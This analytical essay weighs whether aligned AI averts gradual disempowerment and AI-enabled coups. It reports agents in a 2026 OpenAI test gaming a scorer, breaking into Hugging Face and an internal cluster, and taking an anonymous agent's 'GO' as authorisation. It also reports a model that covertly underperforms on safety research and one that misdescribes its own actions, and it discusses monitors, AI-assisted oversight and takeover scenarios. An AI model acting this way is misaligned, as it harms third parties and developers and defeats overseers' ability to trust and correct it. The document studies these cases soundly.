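In the discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a commenter called Ryan objected that if everyone had an AI that was really trying to help them, it could tell them that they were losing control and suggest what to do. One of the paper's authors agreed that it hadn't directly addressed this objection. Ryan assumes "single-single alignment", in which one AI system serves one person, at little extra cost compared with an unaligned system. Shareholders don't want to lose power, so before approving a new way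 of running their company, they would ask their AI how the change would affect them and vote against it if the answer was bad.

They might not even need to cooperate. Christiano has argued that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence, people with aligned AI could copy. People would then keep roughly the share of influence they started with, except that they also like to spend money on other things. In his example, an unaligned AI has 1% of the world's resources and devotes all of it to gaining long-term influence, while humans have 99% and devote a tenth of it. The AI's share of influence becomes

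1 ÷ (1 + 9.9) ≈ 9%.

That is a large gain for the AI, but it happens only once and leaves humans with most of the power.

A defender of the paper answered by imagining a contest between two teams. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B does the same but insists that its humans stay in charge, so it loses. Ryan replied that if alignment is solved, B's AI can pursue power exactly as A's does, as long as it keeps its humans alive and lets them decide in the end how to use the resources. Feeding everyone on Earth costs only about 1% of world output.

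He then worked out what would happen if alignment weren't solved. B's lead over A could be anything from minus three to plus three months, with equal probability, and B spends one month on safety work that has a 50% chance of succeeding. B now wins only if it started more than a month ahead and the work succeeds:

(2 ÷ 6) × (1 ÷ 2) = 1/6,

compared with 1/2 if no delay were necessary. B's prospects are much worse, but because of misalignment, which is the problem that the argument was supposed to set aside.

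In this exchange Ryan seems to have the better of it on whether *all* humans would lose power.

 

Ryan is less reassuring about most of them. Another reader objected that people want more than food, and that keeping everyone as comfortable as they are today would take about as much as the world now produces. If the economy grew a hundredfold, this would again be only 1% of output, but the owners of the AI would have to choose to pay it. Ryan accepts that nearly everyone might lose their job and that power might become extremely unequal, so his objection leaves Drago and Laine's argument largely intact.

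A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* rejected the premise that each AI would serve a person. Companies and states develop and deploy most AI, and they have their own interests, which even chief executives and prime ministers often end up serving. The co-author imagined asking a wise and helpful AI about this. The AI agrees that the country is on course for disempowerment and needs to reform its government massively, but it says it can't advise on anything that might destabilise the state and offers mental health advice instead.

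Ryan agreed that it would be dangerous to align every AI with the mission of some organisation, but he doubted that powerful people would give up their own control. A second critic asked how shareholders would lose their purchasing power, and why no politician could win an election by promising to feed people instead of building more AI. The critic wanted a story, even a caricature, in which each step was plausible. The request is reasonable because the paper describes pressures in much more detail than events. One of the authors had told this critic that the first safeguard to fail would probably be the refusal to give AI systems legal rights, such as the right to own property.

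People might also fail to ask for advice, or ignore it. A commenter called Steven pointed out that Hugo Chávez could have consulted the best economists in the world about price controls in Venezuela and imposed them anyway. Steven also cited the early months of the Covid pandemic, when American officials made it illegal to test people for the virus. With AI assistants, junior staff would have asked about the standard procedure and their superiors would have asked how to avoid embarrassment, but nobody would have asked whether to outlaw testing. Even if the AI had answered every question well, testing would still have been illegal.

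Another reader replied that people who do listen to their AI would keep their influence. If only 1% listened, humanity's control over the future might shrink a hundredfold, but it wouldn't disappear. Steven answered that this argument fails for problems that require nearly everyone to cooperate. A race would continue, for example, if half of the relevant leaders let their AI negotiate an end to it and the other half refused.

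### Serving each person or serving everyone

Company A's owner might ask his AI how to save the business. An honest answer would be to dismiss his only employee. The AI could add that if every company does the same, people will lose their influence over the economy, and that he would be better off under a law that bound all of them. But he can't pass that law himself, and until someone does, his best option is still to dismiss the employee. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment* has said that people might be fine if coordination is easy, but that if it is hard they might walk into the trap "with eyes wide open".

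An AI that served humanity as a whole might refuse to help its user, or push him and his competitors towards an agreement. If alignment means this, which is called value alignment, it solves gradual disempowerment almost by definition, because an AI that helped humanity lose control wouldn't count as aligned. Much of the disagreement about whether alignment is "enough" comes from using the word both for this kind of AI and for one that does as it is told. Similarly, a commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* claimed that corrigibility, broadly an AI's openness to human correction, would solve the problem, but added that Christiano uses the word for something very different.

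The two sides still disagree about facts, especially how hard it would be for people with loyal AI advisers to reach agreements. Choosing AI that serves everyone also has a drawback. Steven noted that an AI that made people wiser would have to favour the wishes they would endorse on reflection over the ones they express. Its developers would decide which wishes counted, and the AI would steer its users by design.

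It is also unclear who would define what humanity wants. One author imagined a government that runs a slightly superhuman AI for its own use. Some officials want the AI's founding rules to put world peace first, and others want them to favour the nation. They settle on muddled rules, which factions keep rewriting, and the AI ends up promoting the growth of one power structure while everyone else is permanently marginalised. Ryan, who had doubted most of the paper, agreed that aligning AI to a target like that could be an existential problem.

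## How far today's AI systems fit the assumption

Most of the arguments so far rest on the assumption that AI does what somebody wants, so the weight their conclusions deserve depends partly on how likely that is. AI can disobey in two very different ways. First, a system may do things that neither its developers nor its users intended, which makes an AI takeover more likely but would also cause trouble for anyone relying on AI to stage a coup. Second, developers may deliberately build a system that refuses certain orders, in which case a refusal means that alignment has worked and a coup has become harder.

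### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of AI exceeding its instructions took place at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the case to training runs in May. OpenAI had cut off many of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) from the internet and from one another. On 12 May, one agent left a note on a shared server asking others for a missing file. On 26 May, another reached the internet through the same server. A team at OpenAI saw signs of both problems in late May, but the people who handled a server failure in early July didn't know about the messages. They rebuilt the server, incidentally erasing the messages, and resumed testing.

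In the test, ExploitGym, a model has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a string of text as proof. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and many of the tasks cannot be solved in the intended way. On the evening of 8 July, an agent with an impossible task posted a request for help where other agents could read it.

Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI investigating what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest were copies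 of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the required text without solving their tasks. But they wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their work and fail them for cheating. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained the text. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly in the hope of learning how the scorer worked. They broke into its systems on 11 July, and Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Other agents later gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI didn't discover the activity until 19 July, after a security alert.

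The agents had clear instructions to use only the intended flaw. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined it because it would help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. They wanted a passing score rather than power, although OpenAI says some began collecting passwords and access because these might help the group. Under Carlsmith's definition, the agents had gone rogue, because they acquired resources in ways that neither user nor designer intended.

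In one exchange, an agent held back from running code on Hugging Face's systems because nobody had authorised it. An agent it didn't know then posted "GO" on a message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and ran the code. This matters particularly for coups because a plotter needs AI systems that can tell whose orders to follow. If they can't, the plotter's opponents could presumably exploit that weakness too.

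Some agents refused. One called the attack "clearly unethical" and wrote, "We won't." But more than 90% of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack quickly joined in.

OpenAI ran these tests with weaker safeguards than its customers get. It later measured how often a model breaks into infrastructure during ExploitGym and found that ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could reduce the rate more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring models' written reasoning but hadn't applied it to these tests. It says the current version of that system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

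The attack is therefore weak evidence of how a released product behaves, but much stronger evidence of what capable AI may do when it has a very hard task and few checks. An executive planning a coup would use AI in roughly those conditions, because the monitoring that keeps a model within its instructions would also record the instructions he gave it.

### Better scores and a shelved model

After the attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards. OpenAI reported a rate of 0% for GPT-6 Astra, launched in September. According to OpenAI's safety overview, Astra also received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks.

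These are large improvements, but they come from OpenAI's own tests. OpenAI acknowledges in the system card, the safety document published with the model, that a model's awareness of being tested limits what the tests can establish. According to Transformer, a publication about AI, the card also states that if Astra tried to underperform covertly, OpenAI "would likely be unable to catch it".

A score of 0% can also hide a rate that matters at scale. Suppose each agent has an independent one in 10,000 chance of going out of bounds. A few hundred test runs would then probably show no failures at all. But OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July, and the chance that none of 30,000 would fail is only

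0.9999^30,000 ≈ 5%.

One failure can also lead to others. In July, more than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of the first message.

At the end of September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reported that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests and sometimes misdescribed what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without checking back. For example, it used outside tools and services without asking, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. Testing worked as it should, because OpenAI caught the problem and called off the launch. But GPT-6 Astra had seemed very good at staying within scope, so a developer can't assume that the next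 version will keep a good trait.

Engadget lists other incidents that came to light during the autumn, in which OpenAI agents broke into Australia's Medicare system and targeted websites of two US government bodies. It also lists more than 50 cases in which agents posted ChatGPT users' images on photo-sharing sites. On 16 September OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* with its first six reports. Two months later, California sued the company, alleging that it had admitted at least 80 cases of agents acting outside their limits. OpenAI rejects the allegations as presented, according to the Czech site Volny's *AI se znovu vymkla kontrole a pronikla do cizích systémů*.

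Some of these cases are much milder than the attack on Hugging Face. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that an agent had written, but never run, scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training models to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. It is hard to tell from a count of 80 whether AI is becoming less obedient, because the count depends on how many tasks the agents performed and how carefully people looked for such cases.

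Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes a rating of the risk from misalignment. In its *System Card* for Claude Opus 5, dated 24 July 2026, it rated the risk from Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model, as "very low" and reported no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 5* quotes a qualification that the risk was higher than for models released before Mythos Preview. In September's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised the rating to "low", explaining that recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain.

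The ratings cover the risk of catastrophic harm, so they don't measure obedience directly. A model that often ignored small instructions could still be rated "very low" if it was too weak, or too well guarded, to cause a catastrophe. The change to "low" also doesn't necessarily mean that the newer models behaved worse, since Anthropic attributed the change to its own uncertainty.

### Rules against helping people seize power

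Developers also want their models to disobey some orders. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, has a short list of things Claude must never do, including helping any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Anthropic reasons that a usurper needs many helpers and that Claude should refuse to be one of them, even if the request comes from Anthropic. *AI-Enabled Coups* gives similar reasoning and recommends similar rules.

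OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, is more general. In its late-2025 versions, OpenAI commits to keeping humanity in control of how AI is used and says it won't let people use its models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic processes.

If models follow these rules, they don't fit the obedience assumption in the case that matters most for a coup. But Anthropic's absolute prohibitions restrict what Claude does and don't require it to prevent other people's wrongdoing. They might therefore not stop Davidson's plotter, who needs only 10% of the army's AI on his side as long as the rest does nothing. The constitution also covers only Claude models for general use, and Anthropic has specialised models that don't fully fit it. Companies also sometimes remove restrictions internally. When OpenAI tested GPT-5.6 Sol in July, for example, it switched off the filters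 that normally block dangerous cybersecurity work.

Whether a model will follow such a rule under pressure is a separate question. The July agents weren't helping anyone seize a country, and most of them were copies of a research model, so their behaviour isn't a direct test. But they often recognised that they were doing something wrong and carried on. A convincing test for coups would have to include long tasks, other AI systems urging the model on, and requests that looked like ordinary work. Asking a model whether it would help overthrow the government would be much less informative.

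Training a model to refuse can also affect work that its developers want done. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Mowshowitz discusses a report from OpenAI's alignment researchers, who had noticed that Astra sometimes abandoned working solutions on safety tasks or reported obstacles that didn't exist. They gave it matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as research on AI capabilities. Astra completed about 10% of the items on a hidden marking scheme when the work was described as safety research, and about 16% when it was described as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference.

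Most of Astra's gap remained after the researchers removed open refusals and cases where its written reasoning showed that it had decided to withhold help. The gap shrank substantially only when they removed every case where the reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt. Telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger.

Marcus Williams of OpenAI suggested that the model finds these tasks suspicious but doesn't want to refuse openly. Safety researchers often ask a model to attack or deceive another model, which can look like misuse. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, gave much the same explanation. Neel Nanda objected that an aligned model would tell the user it didn't want to help. Both points seem right. The motive may be fairly harmless, but a model that conceals its refusal is still misaligned. The same training may have produced both the refusals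 OpenAI wanted and the unwanted concealment.

A plotter's AI might also quietly do the job badly instead of obeying him or objecting. The officials trying to stop him could have the same problem with their AI.

### Whether good behaviour will carry over

Before the events of the summer, some researchers had become much more confident about alignment. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. For the new estimate, he assumed no further progress on alignment. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, he found current models more aligned than he had expected, and he is optimistic about using weaker, aligned models to monitor stronger ones. Adrià Garriga-Alonso had left his job in AI safety in December 2025 because he saw no point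 in more speculative alignment work.

Garriga-Alonso gives two main reasons for optimism. One is that language models learn from human writing. In the 2010s, many researchers expected advanced AI to learn by trial and error in simulated environments, the way the program AlphaGo Zero learned Go by playing millions of games against itself. It wasn't clear how anyone would teach such a system human values. A language model learns a good deal about human values before its developers start training it to behave well.

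The other reason is that developers can make mistakes and learn from them. A mistake would be final only if one new model suddenly became powerful enough to overcome everyone else. Garriga-Alonso doesn't expect this, because new models need enormous investment and improve fairly slowly during training, and progress has so far been smooth.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, also thinks developers can improve their safeguards step by step. But he says they are still working "on easy mode", because models aren't really superhuman yet. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, agrees that the crucial problem is overseeing systems smarter than people. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, one of the three investigators of the July attack, expects many methods to start failing once models are far beyond human ability.

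Their concern is partly about training. Developers reward a model for good work and correct it for bad work, which requires someone to tell the difference. If a model produces research that no human can properly judge, its developers may end up rewarding work that only looks good. Another concern is opportunity. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that a system more powerful than people has far more options, including hiding what it does. Good behavior from a model that has never had those options is weak evidence of how it would act if it had them.

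The July attack bears on both sides of this dispute. Agents could tell that the attack was wrong, which supports the claim that models learn human values from text, but they usually went ahead anyway.

The investigation also gave some idea of what it is like to depend on AI for oversight. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol agents to read most of the material. These agents made mistakes that the investigators missed for some time, and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. The investigators found no case of Sol lying in its analysis, but they couldn't rule it out, and copies of Sol had taken part in the attack. AI let the investigators cover this much material in six days, but they already had to take much of its work on trust. Earlier in the year, Greenblatt had told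 Transformer that basic methods for using AI to help supervise AI had worked better than he expected, though researchers had put less effort into them than he had hoped.

OpenAI seemed to correct much of Sol's behaviour in Astra within a couple of months. But nearly eight weeks passed between the first unintended internet access and the alert that led OpenAI to the attackers. Developers can learn from a failure only if somebody notices it in time, and a more capable system could do far more damage in eight weeks. One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity on Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot and said it might be the last one.

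This evidence doesn't show that superhuman AI will be disobedient. The July agents had impossible tasks, reduced safeguards and training that had sometimes rewarded cheating, and developers can change all three. Investigators could also mostly tell from the agents' reasoning what they were trying to do. Neither these agents' failures nor Astra's 0% is a sound basis for predicting how every future system will behave.

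Better evidence about current models may be coming. In November OpenAI gave four outside organisations access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it. METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which trains a model by rewarding it for good results. Even a very reassuring finding would not show what happens when models become too capable for people to check.

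How likely alignment is to be solved depends on how much effort companies and governments make, as well as on whether it is technically feasible. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in December 2025 that safe AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation because they would need to make their systems millions of times safer, Transformer reported. Greenblatt has written that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

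### How much the forecasts change

Dalrymple's revision might seem to make the study of obedient AI far more important. Suppose, for simplicity, that extinction is the only form an AI takeover could take. His estimate of the chance of avoiding it rose from 50–60% to 92–95%. If nothing else changed, a danger that arises only when humanity avoids AI takeover would become between

0.92 ÷ 0.60 ≈ 1.5

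and

0.95 ÷ 0.50 = 1.9

times as likely. This is a modest change for such a dramatic revision. Somebody who started with a 90% chance of takeover and came to agree with Dalrymple's lower figure would see the same danger become 9.5 times as likely (0.95 ÷ 0.10). The dispute over superhuman AI therefore matters most to people who are now very pessimistic.

But Dalrymple could be right about extinction even if AI systems weren't obedient. They might regularly exceed their instructions, take orders from one another or quietly do bad work. A plotter who had to rely on such systems might see his coup collapse on the first day, even though AI never came close to taking over.

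## Can the risk of a coup be separated from the risk of AI takeover?

A study that assumes obedient AI can estimate the harm a coup would do without estimating the chance of AI takeover. This works only if the two risks don't affect each other, and they probably do. A successful coup might end the competition that makes AI takeover likely. A plotter might also give a misaligned system an army, which it could then use to take over. In either case, preventing the coup would also change the chance of AI takeover, and might increase it.

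### A coup that heads off something worse

In April 2025, readers debated this question in an online discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*. Davidson had claimed that work on coups would be worthwhile even if human takeover was only a tenth as bad as AI takeover, because so few people were doing it. One reader rejected this reasoning and argued that a human takeover "might be the best thing that could happen to humanity", because most of the risk of AI takeover comes from racing and a human takeover ends the race. According to the reader, if a human takeover destroys 10% of the future's value and an AI takeover destroys nearly all of it, anyone who puts the chance of AI takeover above 10% should prefer the human one.

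The reader added the condition that a human takeover must displace the same proportion of futures with AI takeover as of futures with no takeover at all.

Finnveden, who co-wrote the report, agreed that AI takeover would be much less likely after a successful coup. The race inside that country would be over, and people would have some evidence that the AI was aligned, because it had seized a country on somebody's orders and then handed him the power. But he rejected the reader's assumption that the coup succeeds. A plotter has to trust AI to seize power for him, and he can't easily have people supervise it, since most people oppose what he is doing. A misaligned system would therefore have an excellent opportunity to keep the power for itself. If the plotter ends up in charge anyway, alignment was probably going well and AI takeover was unlikely even without him. So a successful coup mostly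 replaces futures in which nobody would have taken over.

Some invented numbers show how strong this effect could be. Suppose that AI is misaligned in 30% of the futures where someone attempts a coup, and that it would take over in all of those if nobody did. Suppose also that the plotter ends up securely in power in 10% of the attempts with misaligned AI and in 80% of the attempts with aligned AI. The share of successful coups that displace an AI takeover is then

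(0.3 × 0.1) ÷ (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 5%,

which is only half of what the reader's argument needs.

### Working it out

Let the loss from an AI takeover be 1, the loss from a human takeover d, and the loss from a future with neither 0. Let q be the share of the futures a coup displaces that would have ended in AI takeover, and let r be the chance that AI takeover follows the coup anyway. Without the coup, the expected loss is q. With it, the loss is 1 with probability r and d otherwise, which comes to d + (1 − d)r. The coup therefore changes the expected loss by

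d + (1 − d)r − q.

A negative result means that the coup does more good than harm. All the values in the table are illustrative.

| d | q | r | Change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0 | +0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | +0.07 |

With q at 0.3 and r at 0, the coup replaces a 30% chance of losing everything with the certain loss of a tenth of the future's value. This is the reader's case, and the arithmetic supports it. If q is only 0.05, as Finnveden's point suggests it might be, the coup gives up a tenth of the future's value to avoid an expected loss of a twentieth. If q and r are both 0.3, the coup doesn't reduce the chance of AI takeover, and it still loses a tenth of the future's value in the 70% of cases where the dictator keeps power. With q at 0.3, the coup is an improvement only if it brings the chance of AI takeover below (0.3 − 0.1) ÷ 0.9, or about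 22%.

If every AI system obeys the people in charge of it, AI never takes over, with or without a coup, so q and r are both 0. The change is then d, and an analyst can treat the coup as pure loss. But a coup scenario only needs to assume that the plotter's own AI obeys. Other companies' systems might still be misaligned, so q could be above 0, and if the plotter can suppress those systems, r is close to 0. This narrower assumption is the most favorable to pre-emption. Whether a coup looks purely harmful or possibly useful can therefore depend on whose AI the writer assumes to be obedient.

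Another participant doubted that r would be low, because a coup would leave countries still racing each other, probably recklessly. Finnveden replied that any AI able to carry out a coup must already be very capable, so a country with a big lead could probably soon end the international race too. A ruler who had just overthrown his own government would presumably be willing to try. Finnveden accepted that this argument fails if the race is very tight.

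The same participant thought a successful coup would be weak evidence that the AI was aligned, because misaligned AI might take over the United States through a human leader if that was convenient, and keep using him while it gathered more power. It would be stronger evidence that the country had neglected precautions. Almost nobody wants a coup, and some of the measures against one, such as audits, also protect against misaligned AI. A country that had neglected them had probably neglected basic alignment work too.

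That would raise q, which by itself strengthens the case for pre-emption, but it would also raise r. If both were 0.6, the change would be 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 − 0.6 = +0.04. The coup would add less harm, because humanity was already likely to lose everything, but it still wouldn't reduce the risk.

Finnveden noticed that this disagreement is partly about words. A coup like the one Reeves would stage with misaligned AI could count as a human takeover or an AI takeover, and Finnveden said the practical upshot would be the same. To see why, suppose there are 100 coups with d at 0.1, and in 30 of them the ruler is a puppet of AI that would have taken over anyway. If all 100 count as human takeovers, then q = r = 0.3 and the change is +0.07 per coup, or +7 in total. If the 30 count as AI takeovers instead, the remaining 70 have q = r = 0 and a change of +0.1 each, which also totals +7. The 30 add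 nothing because everything was lost in them either way.

### What plotting does to the risk

Davidson also replied to the reader, agreeing that his remark had assumed work against coups would not change the risk of AI takeover, and that this assumption might be false. But he thought such work would usually lower both risks, and he gave general reasons for this before discussing particular safeguards.

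If the winner of the AI race could personally rule everyone else, winning would be worth more and losing would be worse, so developers and governments would have a stronger incentive to race. This effect doesn't appear in the formula, because it operates before any coup and even if nobody attempts one. Making coups visibly harder could slow the race a little by reducing what the winner could gain.

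Misaligned AI could also exploit greedy people. It might offer an ambitious official ways to increase his power, and gain influence itself each time he accepted. Davidson calls this "divide and rule" and believes the Conquistadors did something similar. Institutions that stop people from grabbing power illegitimately would leave such an AI with fewer people to exploit. For example, the adviser that proposed secret loyalties to Nathan Reeves would have been much less dangerous if Reeves had needed other people's approval.

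Finally, Davidson expects anyone who attempts a takeover to behave recklessly. A plotter might

- train advanced AI to hide its loyalties and pass every alignment audit;
- release AI widely without proper safeguards;
- get one company's systems into the military;
- carry out an AI adviser's plan that he doesn't fully understand and that nobody independent has checked.

Davidson told Filan that he saw no reason why making a system loyal to its chief executive should add much to the risk of misalignment, but here he lists training AI to conceal its loyalties among the steps that would "massively increase AI risk". He could hold both views if he thinks the concealment is dangerous and the loyalty is not, but a secret loyalty involves both.

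Reckless steps do damage even when the coup fails. Suppose that a successful coup would reduce the expected loss by 0.2, as in the reader's case. A failed one leaves compromised systems behind and raises the chance of AI takeover by ten percentage points. If plotters succeed with probability p, the average change per attempt is

−0.2p + 0.1(1 − p),

which is negative only when p is above one third. Someone who shared all the reader's other premises would still have to think that plotters succeed fairly often before welcoming their attempts.

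A coup might also come too late to pre-empt an AI takeover. On AXRP, Davidson distinguished military coups from "executive coups", in which an elected leader gradually removes the checks on his power. His main example was Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades but which most observers considered authoritarian by 2020. AI might speed up such a process, but the race to build stronger systems would continue while the leader was still removing those checks.

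### Whether a human ruler would be worse

The case for pre-emption also depends on d. When r is 0, a coup is an improvement only if q is greater than d. If d is 0.5, AI takeover would have to be more likely than not in the futures that the coup displaces. If d is 1 or more, no values of q and r make the coup an improvement.

In *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) leans towards putting d above 1, so the figure of a tenth was a concession. The note, which he calls rough, compares a person using AI to take over the world with AI taking over for itself. A coup in one country might do less harm than either. Davidson told AXRP that past coups have often been less bad than one in the United States would be, because most replaced governments that were already bad.

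He starts by observing that the AI systems of early 2025 were more patient, honest and unselfish than people. Evolution rewarded humans for being selfish whenever they could get away with it, and everyday life still often does. Developers can choose what behavior to reward in an AI system and can monitor it far more closely than society monitors a person.

Davidson reasons that AI could have better values than people on average and still have worse values when it takes over, because its values are so much more uncertain. The average person and the average AI system aren't the ones who seize power. As an invented example, suppose values are scored from 0 (worst) to 100 (best). Nine in ten people score 50 and the tenth scores 30, for an average of 48. Nine in ten AI systems score 80 and the tenth scores 0, for an average of 72. If only those below 40 seize power, a human usurper scores 30 and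 an AI usurper scores 0.

Davidson then weakens this argument. He thinks the decision to seize power depends mostly on respect for law, property and freedom, and only partly on long-term goals. In the example, if goals did not affect the decision, the average AI usurper would score 72 and the average human usurper 48. An AI takeover would prove that developers had failed to make AI cooperative and open to correction, but it would be only moderate evidence that the rest of its values were bad.

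Davidson also expects the kind of person who takes over the world to be self-obsessed and perhaps vengeful or sadistic, whereas AI with strange goals would have no particular reason to be cruel. A human ruler might also make mistakes that a very intelligent system wouldn't. Davidson admits that the ruler could ask AI for advice, and that a secure ruler in a world of abundance would have less reason to mistreat people.

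Readers of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* objected to Davidson's starting point. One argued that a sufficiently capable system would behave well in training whatever its goals were, because good behaviour earns reward and keeps the system safe until it can take over. Developers could then infer nothing about its goals from its behaviour. Davidson's wording later moved some way towards this view. In the January 2025 version, developers reward AI only for "being nice and helpful", while in the May revision they reward it for "appearing" so.

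He also concedes that companies may train future systems mostly by rewarding whatever works on automated tasks such as programming. The resulting drives might lead AI to waste large parts of the future, although he expects it to keep some concern for people. The attack on Hugging Face, more than a year after his revision, makes this worry look well founded.

A commenter whom others in the discussion call evhub thought the comparison was right if alignment is easy and wrong if it is hard. Davidson asked whether the difficulty affects how bad an AI takeover would be, or only how likely it is. The commenter said it affects both. This matters a great deal, since most AI takeovers would happen where alignment is hard. If easy and hard worlds are equally common, and AI takes over in 5% of the easy ones and 50% of the hard ones, then

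0.50 ÷ (0.50 + 0.05) ≈ 91%

of all AI takeovers happen in hard worlds. A kindly AI ruler in an easy world would hardly affect the average.

Readers disagreed about what a misaligned system would want in a hard world. Davidson expects AI to pursue goals that people can recognise, because humans and AI use similar concepts. One critic pointed to systems that learned the wrong goal in training, such as one that learned to identify rulers in medical images instead of tumours. Another reader replied that this shows only that AI may not care about what its developers intended, and the critic accepted the distinction. But a recognisable goal can still be worthless. People understand rulers, yet a future devoted to them would be about as bad as one devoted to something incomprehensible.

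The same critic argued that an AI takeover is far more likely than a coup to end in extinction, because most of what people want beyond physical comfort involves other people. Even a tyrant wants somebody to love or fear him, and while people survive, they may eventually get a better world. A sceptic answered that no human has ever had enough power to test whether a tyrant would keep other people around. Hitler needed collaborators, but a ruler with advanced AI could replace everyone with artificial companions he liked better. The critic's point about recovery seems stronger than the one about a tyrant's wish for company, but it is also less convincing if AI keeps the ruler alive and in power indefinitely.

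A reader suggested that distance might also limit the damage, because a dictator would make life terrible near him but care little about other galaxies, so most of the universe could turn out well. Someone else replied that a ruler determined to live as long as possible would send out self-replicating probes to collect all the matter and energy they could reach, leaving none for other people.

These disputes make a single value of d misleading, because d, q and r all depend on how hard alignment is. If it is easy, d may be close to 1, but AI takeover is unlikely, so a coup has little to pre-empt. If it is hard, d may be as low as 0.1 and q may be high, but the plotter's AI is probably misaligned too, which makes r high. With illustrative values, the change in loss is

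easy (d = 1, q = r = 0.05): 1 − 0.05 = +0.95

hard (d = 0.1, q = r = 0.5): 0.1 + 0.45 − 0.5 = +0.05.

The case for pre-emption relies on values of d and q that fit a world where alignment is hard and a value of r that fits a world where it is easy. These values could occur together, since one project might solve alignment while its rivals fail, but this is much less likely than it would seem from estimating the three numbers separately.

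The formula also assumes that a future without any takeover loses no value. One of Davidson's readers wasn't confident that the world would do well even under the US government's control. In the discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups*, another reader feared for everyone outside the country that controls the most powerful AI, whether or not that country has a coup. If they are right, a coup would destroy less value than the formula implies.

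### Safeguards that help with both

In practice, people choose between safeguards that affect the two risks differently. Finnveden told the reader that anyone who considers human takeover only a tenth as bad as AI takeover has to be "pretty careful" about side effects on the risk of AI takeover. The table sorts some safeguards by their likely effects. Most entries follow Davidson's judgements in the discussion, but the one on refusal reflects a dispute among readers.

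| Measure | Risk of a coup | Risk of AI takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Audits for hidden aims | Lower | Lower |
| Security against tampering with models | Lower | Lower |
| Clear rules for AI in government and the military | Lower | Lower |
| Openness about AI capabilities and large uses of computing power | Lower | Probably lower |
| AI that refuses to help with a coup | Lower | Disputed |
| A single centralised project | Higher | Perhaps lower |

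Audits are worthwhile even on assumptions that favour the first reader. Suppose plotters would succeed in 5 of every 100 futures, and each coup would reduce the expected loss by 0.2. Audits that stopped all five coups would increase the total expected loss by 5 × 0.2 = 1. But if they also cut the chance of AI takeover in the other 95 futures from 30% to 28%, they would reduce it by 95 × 0.02 = 1.9. Even a small improvement in alignment can outweigh the supposed benefit of the coups, because plotters succeed in only a few futures, while AI might be misaligned in all of them.

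Security also helps against both risks. The obstacles that keep an executive from secretly training a new model to be loyal to them also make it harder for a misaligned model, or people it has manipulated, to pass its aims on to its successors. Davidson thinks this could be crucial. A reader noted that an outside hacker could also plant a secret loyalty by impersonating a trusted employee or altering the training code.

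Another reader, commenting on *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, connected security to d. If a company protects its models poorly, they may end up under the control of someone able and willing to rob a large company or a government, and that person would probably be a worse ruler than the typical AI usurper. If security is good, a better person is likely to be in control, and the comparison no longer favours AI. Strong security could therefore make a human takeover rarer and less harmful.

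Davidson is less certain about openness. Someone who trusts one company to win the race and solve alignment might fear that publicity would hinder it. Davidson replies that no company or project deserves that much trust.

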